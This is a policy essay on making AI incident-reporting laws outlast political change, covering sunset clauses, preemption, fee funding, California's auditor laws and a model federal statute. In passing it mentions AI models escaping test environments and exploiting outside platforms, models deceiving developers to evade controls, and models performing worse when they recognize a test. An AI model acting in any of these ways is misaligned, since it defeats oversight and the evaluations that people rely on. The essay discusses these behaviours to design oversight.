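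Automatic renewal could also preserve a rule that is too weak. Bullock raises a similar concern about preemption, worrying that passing the June 2026 draft might mean "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so if Congress blocked state laws and then failed to update its own, nobody else could respond to new dangers. The concern applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption has no end date.

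Without preemption, a weak federal duty would do less harm because states could add stronger ones. Bullock also argues that a federal law could be worth having even if the Commerce Department ran it badly at first, since a later administration that took the risks more seriously would already have the authority it needed. That benefit depends on the law still being in force by then. The remaining danger is that legislators might point to the weak rule as proof that they had already dealt with the problem.

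### Powers over people and duties to inform them

People regain some protection from the government when a coercive power expires, but the public or its representatives lose information when a reporting duty does. On this view, the government should have to justify keeping a power, and those who want to end a reporting duty should have to justify ending it.

Some of the oldest American arguments for end dates concerned government powers. The Constitution limits military funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make Congress vote regularly on whether to keep an army. Gersen explains that Hamilton also expected the opposition to use each vote to warn the public. If Congress did not renew the funding, the army would lose its money and be less able to threaten liberty. The public gains no similar protection when a duty to disclose dangerous AI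 incidents lapses.

The distinction is useful but incomplete, because requiring reports is itself a use of government power. Officials can fine a company that refuses to comply, and writing the reports takes time. Dickinson and Frazier point to the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must prepare for major projects. These typically cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although little information exists on their overall costs and benefits. If nobody uses a report, letting the requirement expire saves money and the public loses almost nothing.

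Compliance costs can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Frazier reports that medium-sized businesses spent about $3 million each to comply with the EU's data protection law, compared with $16 million for Fortune 500 companies, which are far larger. Thierer similarly argues that "paperwork favors the powerful". This is a strong argument for regularly reviewing a duty like Colorado's original one, which would have covered many ordinary businesses. It is much weaker for frontier AI reports, because only companies that can afford to train the largest models would have to file them.

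Intrusive reports are a harder case. Biden's proposed rule for cloud companies would have made them report on foreign customers who trained large models. Those customers might have had good reasons for secrecy, and the rule's expiry would have protected them. An incident report could raise the same problem if it included a user's private conversations with an AI model. The distinction is therefore weaker when a company reports on other people than when it reports on its own products and conduct. A single law may need to treat the two kinds of reporting differently, for instance by keeping the duty to report an incident but putting an end date on any power to demand users' names.

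Lawmakers can use an end date to weaken a rule over time, but they can also use one to strengthen it if the provision that expires is a concession to companies. PYMNTS reported that a bill to revise Colorado's AI law would have let companies fix a violation before the state took action against them, but only until January 1, 2030. State Senator Robert Rodriguez pushed for the time limit because he didn't want the concession to be permanent. If legislators did nothing, companies would lose this leniency but keep their duties.

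### An illustration in numbers

A simple model with made-up numbers can show when an end date is worth its risks. Let *p* be the chance that a rule should continue, *L* the loss if a good rule ends, and *S* the loss if a bad rule stays.

Suppose that with a sunset, legislators renew 70 percent of good rules and 40 percent of bad ones. They then lose 30 percent of the good rules and keep 40 percent of the bad. Without a sunset, suppose they repeal 5 percent of good rules and 10 percent of bad ones, so 90 percent of the bad rules stay. The expected losses are:

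- with a sunset: *p* × 0.30 × *L* + (1 − *p*) × 0.40 × *S*
- without a sunset: *p* × 0.05 × *L* + (1 − *p*) × 0.90 × *S*

The table sets *L* at 10 and *S* at 4, which makes losing a good rule two and a half times as harmful as keeping a bad one.

| Case | Loss from good rules ending | Loss from bad rules staying | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8, sunset | 0.8 × 0.30 × 10 = 2.40 | 0.2 × 0.40 × 4 = 0.32 | 2.72 |
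| *p* = 0.8, no sunset | 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.90 × 4 = 0.72 | 1.12 |
| *p* = 0.3, sunset | 0.3 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.40 × 4 = 1.12 | 2.02 |
| *p* = 0.3, no sunset | 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.90 × 4 = 2.52 | 2.67 |

With these numbers, a sunset is better for a rule that is probably bad and worse for one that is probably good. The two designs are equal when *p* is about 0.44.

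The result also depends on whether legislators can tell good rules from bad ones. If they renewed 55 percent of each, the loss with a sunset at *p* = 0.3 would rise to 2.89, so the sunset would be worse even for a doubtful rule. This illustrates Gersen's caveat that an end date is of little use if legislators ignore what they have learned.

Automatic renewal with a serious review might fall between the two designs. If the review led legislators to repeal 25 percent of bad rules instead of 10 percent, and still only 5 percent of good ones, the loss would be 1.00 at *p* = 0.8 and 2.25 at *p* = 0.3. Both losses are lower than with no sunset, but for the doubtful rule, a sunset's loss is still slightly lower.

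So far the model assumes that the rule passes with or without a sunset. If a good rule never passes, the public loses its benefits, so at *p* = 0.8 the expected loss from having no rule is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Supporters who are certain they could pass a version with a sunset should hold out for a permanent one only if they think its chance of passing is above about 77 percent. A sunset can therefore be a sensible concession even for a rule that would be better without one.

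Researchers could estimate some of these inputs. They could follow a large sample of reporting duties, with and without end dates, and count how many survived. Independent reviewers would have to judge whether each duty was good or bad before the vote, because the result might influence a later judgment. Auditors could help estimate *p* by checking whether anyone used the reports, and companies' compliance costs would provide part of *S*.

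*L* is much harder to measure, because the main value of an AI report may be a warning that prevents a rare disaster. If *L* were 100 instead of 10, the sunset would be worse for any rule with more than about a 7 percent chance of being good. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about sunsets even if they accept the same evidence on how legislatures behave.

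## Designs meant to outlast an election

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for independent AI safety assessors. Nine days later he ordered agencies to work faster, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives the new deadline as May 1, 2027. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The next governor could drop the 2027 deadline with a new order, but changing the 2028 deadline would take another law.

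Drafters who want a reporting duty to survive a change of government must choose between an order and a statute. They also have to decide who pays for the work, who receives the reports, what happens to state law, and when the duty comes up for review.

### Statute or executive order

Gaikwad and colleagues compared AI rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union and concluded in November 2026 that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". One of their American examples is the duty to tell people when an agency uses AI, which the White House imposed by memorandum and dropped a year later.

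They also describe the federal AI inventories as an exception. The inventories began by executive order and have survived two changes of president. But a statute has also required them since 2022, so only the first change, in 2021, tested whether the order could last on its own.

Supporters of AI oversight who hold out for a statute may get nothing. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025 before it became law. The country's rules on the government's own use of AI are still in force, although they rest on a directive that the executive can amend at any time. Even an enacted statute can fail to last, as Colorado's first AI Act did.

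The form of a duty also affects who can enforce it. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the policy explicitly creates no enforceable right. Officials who ignore it answer only to their superiors, who may want them to ignore it. A federal statute that requires publication can give members of the public grounds to sue. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had not received campaign finance information that they said the law made public. Nobody could bring a similar suit over incident reports that the law keeps confidential.

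### Money and staff

A legislature can end a reporting requirement in practice by not funding it. Fees from the companies that file reports can reduce this risk, but only if the agency may spend them without asking the legislature each year.

California's new registry of AI auditors doesn't meet that condition. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the law that created the registry, auditors' yearly fees go into a special fund that the agency can spend only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". The fees will go unspent if legislators appropriate nothing.

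California voters gave a state privacy agency stronger protection when they created it by ballot measure in 2020. The measure guarantees the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and legislators can amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose.

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 by having the Federal Reserve fund it, up to a set limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money, and that July Congress nearly halved the limit. The arrangement had provided money without further action by Congress. It couldn't stop Congress from changing the law or make a director ask for the money, so an agency's own leaders can leave a permanent duty unfunded.

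Fees for frontier AI would also come from very few companies. The June 2026 draft authorized $100 million a year for the federal center. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. If 15 companies split the center's cost equally, each would pay about $6.7 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of yearly AI spending for a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years. The companies could afford it, but an office funded by 15 companies may hesitate to anger one of them. Fees can also reintroduce an end date. The Food and Drug Administration's authority to charge drug companies expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

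A program's survival depends as much on its staff as on its money. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's law on safety assessors would have created a standing commission. The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which has many other duties. A separate commission would have cost more, but its members would have had a strong interest in defending the program.

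### More than one recipient

If a single office receives every report, a hostile or careless director can make the reporting requirement pointless. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Those who opted in would also get the redacted version of each large developer's yearly compliance audit. They could enforce the reporting duties themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

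Consumer finance offers some evidence that this can work. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the bank Capital One, alleging that it had cost savers more than $2 billion in interest. The bureau's new leaders dropped the case in February. In May, New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts.

If the underlying statute lapses, all the recipients stop receiving reports at once. An attorney general may also have nobody who can judge a report about a model's behavior. If states received their copies from the federal office, closing that office would cut them off, so it would be safer for companies to send reports to the states directly. But each extra copy makes a leak more likely, which is a serious concern when a report describes a security failure.

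California's SB 53 avoids most of that risk by sending incident reports to one place, the Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to a copy published by the law firm Sidley. The exemption protects companies' secrets, but outsiders will have trouble noticing if the office stops following up.

### Overlapping laws and the preemption gap

Reporting is also more likely to survive a repeal if several governments require it separately. If Illinois repealed its frontier AI law, a company operating nationwide would still have to send incident reports to California and New York, the other two states covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

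If each of the three states had a 10 percent chance of repealing its law over the next few years, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three laws would be 0.1 percent. If there were also a 20 percent chance that Congress would preempt all three at once, the chance of losing them all would rise to about 20 percent. Laws in more states would do almost nothing to reduce the risk from preemption.

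Overlap also takes up companies' time. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly objected that California's 2026 auditor laws would add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). States can limit the burden by accepting each other's paperwork. One of those laws, SB 813, requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for substantially similar requirements.

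Preemption is most dangerous when it outlasts the federal reporting duty that replaced the state ones. If reporting ended after three years and preemption after six, for example, there would be three years in which federal law required no reports and states could not require them. Matching end dates, like those in the June 2026 draft, prevent this gap.

However, matching expiration dates help only when the reporting duty expires. If officials stop accepting reports, the federal law and the ban on state duties both stay in force. Congress could cover this case by making preemption apply only while the federal office is doing its job. The table compares the options.

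| Situation | Preemption ends on the same date as the duty | Preemption has no end date | Preemption depends on a working federal office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty expires | State duties resume | Companies owe no reports | State duties resume |
| Federal duty is in force, but the office stops taking reports | State duties stay blocked until the end date | State duties stay blocked | State duties resume |
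| Federal duty is in force and the office works | Companies report federally | Companies report federally | Companies report federally |

State duties may not resume smoothly, because a state might have repealed its law or moved its staff to other work while the federal law applied. The FRONTIER Act has no end date, so its duties and its preemption of state law could not expire at different times. But if the new Under Secretary neglected the reports, states still could not require their own.

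### Continuing until a recorded vote

Legislators can review a reporting requirement regularly without risking a lapse. The law can require an independent evaluation, followed by a recorded vote in each chamber on whether to keep the requirement, with reporting continuing by default if the vote never happens. The evaluation is meant to prevent an uninformed renewal like Utah's in 2025.

Even if both chambers voted to end a federal duty, they would still have to pass a repeal. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change legal duties only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. The vote is meant to make legislators read the evaluation and take a recorded position.

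Congress can also set aside its own instructions. A 2003 law created a warning system for Medicare. When a forecast showed the program relied too heavily on general tax revenue, the president had to propose legislation and Congress had to consider it quickly. President Bush sent a proposal in 2008 after the first warning, but the House voted to suspend its part of the procedure. Congress could do the same with an AI review, though reporting would continue in the meantime.

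The evaluator should not depend on the office under review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a reasonable choice because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on the market for independent assessors, but not on whether the reporting duties work. To evaluate those duties, the GAO would also need a legal right to see confidential reports.

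The design has a more basic limit because a legislature cannot bind its successors. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, although the Court held in the same case that Georgia could not take back land it had already sold. A reporting law creates no such property right, so a later Congress could repeal both the reporting duty and any clause saying that the duty may end only after an evaluation. California's privacy measure is harder to undo because voters passed it, but federal law could still override it.

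### Event triggers and the shelf life of an audit

A trigger based on a fixed date takes effect whether or not anything has changed. One based on an event can follow the technology more closely, but people have to agree that the event has happened.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this trade-off for a possible treaty capping the computation used in training. A fixed term that ends in a vote is easy to verify, but its end date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and lobbyists can plan their efforts around it. A condition such as expert agreement that AI has become safe enough would track the danger better, but signatories could argue endlessly over whether they had met it, and companies would try to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed period during which a new organization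 works out the conditions for relaxing the cap.

Aviation regulators use event triggers for the software tools that help certify aircraft. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains the standard, called DO-330, which separates three cases:

- If nothing relevant has changed, the earlier approval still counts.
- If only the setting has changed, the approval counts if the applicant shows that the new setting is equivalent to the old one.
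- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyze the effects and requalify the parts that the change affects.

In aviation, the applicant has to prove after a change that the old approval is still valid. A similar AI rule would require a company to show that last year's audit still applied to a model it had since modified. Zietsman also suggests a maximum time between reviews, in case nothing triggers one, and a named person responsible for starting the review. He calls the comparison an analogy and uses it to promote his own framework for documents that govern AI systems. Aviation's experience doesn't prove that the method would work for AI, where a small update can change behavior in ways that are hard to predict.

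*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides better evidence that yearly audits can go out of date. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models act as investors and decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini had used to test it. The fourth still had the same name but behaved differently, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

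Customers may get little warning when a provider changes a model. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice and missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes and a record of which version produced each answer.

The replacement models also favored elite founders, but by different amounts, so the old audit's finding of bias still held while its measurements were out of date. This suggests that regulators should keep the duty to audit and update the evidence more often.

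The study measured bias in one kind of decision, so it doesn't show how long the results of a test for dangerous abilities stay valid. Frontier developers are also in a different position from the one studied, because they know when they have changed their own models. A law can require them to disclose each change, but it must define which changes count. Requiring an audit only after "substantial" changes will tempt developers to describe big updates as minor, while requiring one after every change may leave auditors spending their time on trivial fixes.

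### Choosing the date

Some expiration dates make a lapse more likely. The laws on cyber threat sharing and chemical security, along with Section 702, all lapsed at a budget deadline or around a congressional recess. These are only three cases, and each law had determined opponents, but a crowded calendar made obstruction easier.

If a law's term runs from enactment, its expiration date depends on when the law happens to pass. Congress often passes laws in December, so a three-year term would often end in December, amid year-end fights over spending. A three-year cycle also alternates between odd and even years, so every second deadline falls in an election year. A two-year or four-year cycle that starts in an odd year avoids this.

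For Congress, late spring of an odd-numbered year is probably best. By then the new Congress has had several months to organize its committees, and the August recess and the September budget deadline are still ahead. The next general election is more than a year away.

If a duty has a sunset clause, an expiry date at a quiet point in the legislative calendar can make renewal harder, because supporters may not find a must-pass bill to attach it to. A quiet date suits a duty that continues by default much better. Its supporters don't need a bill to keep it, and a must-pass bill would mainly be a risk to them because opponents could use it to pass a repeal.

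### California's auditor laws and the advice on SB 53

Newsom signed California's two auditor laws on the same day. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" audits, meaning those needed to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove offenders from the registry and refer their cases to the attorney general.

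Legislators weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

SB 813 lets the state recognize "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The assessed company may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the law, contains two safeguards against neglect. Each organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature, and the agency must "regularly" update its criteria. The law sets no interval for those updates, so an uninterested agency could delay them for years.

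Neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. Companies have one incentive to take part, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. That incentive would remain under a governor who cared little about AI safety, since it depends on lawsuits.

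California Governor Newsom wants to go further. His November 18 announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes a state report that recommends independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations respond to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. They will need new legislation under a new governor.

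Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators agree to make them urgent. A law passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028, a year before auditors must register. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits. Mandatory audits in California would probably conflict with it, but the voluntary system might survive.

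While those plans develop, the state must decide how to run SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which a group led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that early choices will shape California's approach for years. It highlights decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their risk frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

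All three choices affect whether the duty lasts. A vague framework leaves officials little to check, as California found with xAI. Sorting incidents badly could hide a report of stolen model weights among minor faults and make the whole system look useless. The Carnegie report also calls for stronger independent evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, so poor early reports would weaken the case for keeping the law. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

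### An incident-reporting duty in plain words

A federal statute could combine these features as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A company must report if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a model that matches such models on published tests of dangerous abilities. The federal office may raise or lower the number of operations.
2. The company must report any theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or death or serious injury that a model helped cause. It must also report any case outside a test in which a model deceived the company to get around its controls. The office may add to this list but not shorten it.
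3. The first notice is due within 72 hours of discovery, and a full account within 30 days.
4. The company sends both directly to the federal office and to every state attorney general who has opted in and can store them securely. Any of these officials may enforce the duty.
5. Every three months, the company publishes the number of incidents it has reported, even if the number is zero.
6. The company keeps each report and its supporting records for ten years, even if the other duties end.
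7. Companies covered by the law pay a yearly fee, which the office may spend without a new appropriation.
8. The office publishes a summary by March 1 each year. States may not enforce their own incident-reporting duties while the office accepts reports and publishes on time. If it fails to do either for 60 days, they may.
9. The Government Accountability Office, with full access to the reports, evaluates the law by January 31 of each odd-numbered year. Both chambers of Congress vote by June 30 on whether to keep it. The law continues unless Congress repeals it.
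10. If a model outside the law's coverage causes a serious incident, the office must review the coverage rules within 90 days.

The statute lists the incidents that must be reported so that reporting can start before the office writes detailed rules. The federal cyber reporting law left an agency to decide which incidents must be reported, and companies are still waiting for its decision.

### Testing the draft

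Suppose a president who opposes the law takes office on January 20, 2029. The president can't revoke a statute by order, but officials could close the reporting channel that day. Companies would still have to send copies to the attorneys general who had opted in. After 60 days, on March 21, states could also enforce their own laws.

A more careful administration would keep the channel open, publish a thin summary on time and never penalize anyone. State laws would then stay blocked. The office's director could also decline to spend the fees, much as the head of the consumer bureau declined new money. If the administration raised the computation threshold to exempt most companies, the ability tests would still cover the most dangerous models, though officials might let those tests go out of date. The best remaining protections would be the attorneys general and the companies' published incident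 counts. If companies reported 12 incidents publicly and the federal summary included three, journalists could ask about the other nine. But if no attorney general had opted in, nobody outside the administration could punish a company that stopped reporting.

A deadlocked Congress is less of a threat, because opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal the reporting duty. The office could use its fees during a government shutdown, and the reports would continue even if Congress missed the June 30 vote.

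Opponents could still attach a ban on spending the fees to a must-pass bill. Legislators who would never vote openly to end incident reporting might accept such a ban to avoid a shutdown. Protecting useful duties from accidental expiry would also keep flawed ones in place when Congress is deadlocked. If the evaluation found that most 72-hour notices were wrong, only Congress could change the deadline, and companies might spend years filing notices that nobody trusted.

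The computation threshold would probably go out of date even under a government that supported oversight. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take a tenth as many about three years and four months later. A law based only on computation would no longer cover that model, but the draft still would, through the ability tests, and the office could lower the threshold without waiting for Congress.

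Covering too many models would matter less than covering too few. As computing gets cheaper, many ordinary models may pass 10²⁶ operations, but their developers would have to do little more than pay a fee and submit a quarterly count unless something went wrong. The office could then raise the threshold.

The ability tests are harder to rely on. A small company may not run them or may not realize that the law covers its model, and some models may perform worse when they recognize a test. The office would have to review its coverage rules after a serious incident at such a company, but only if a victim, an employee or a journalist made the incident known.
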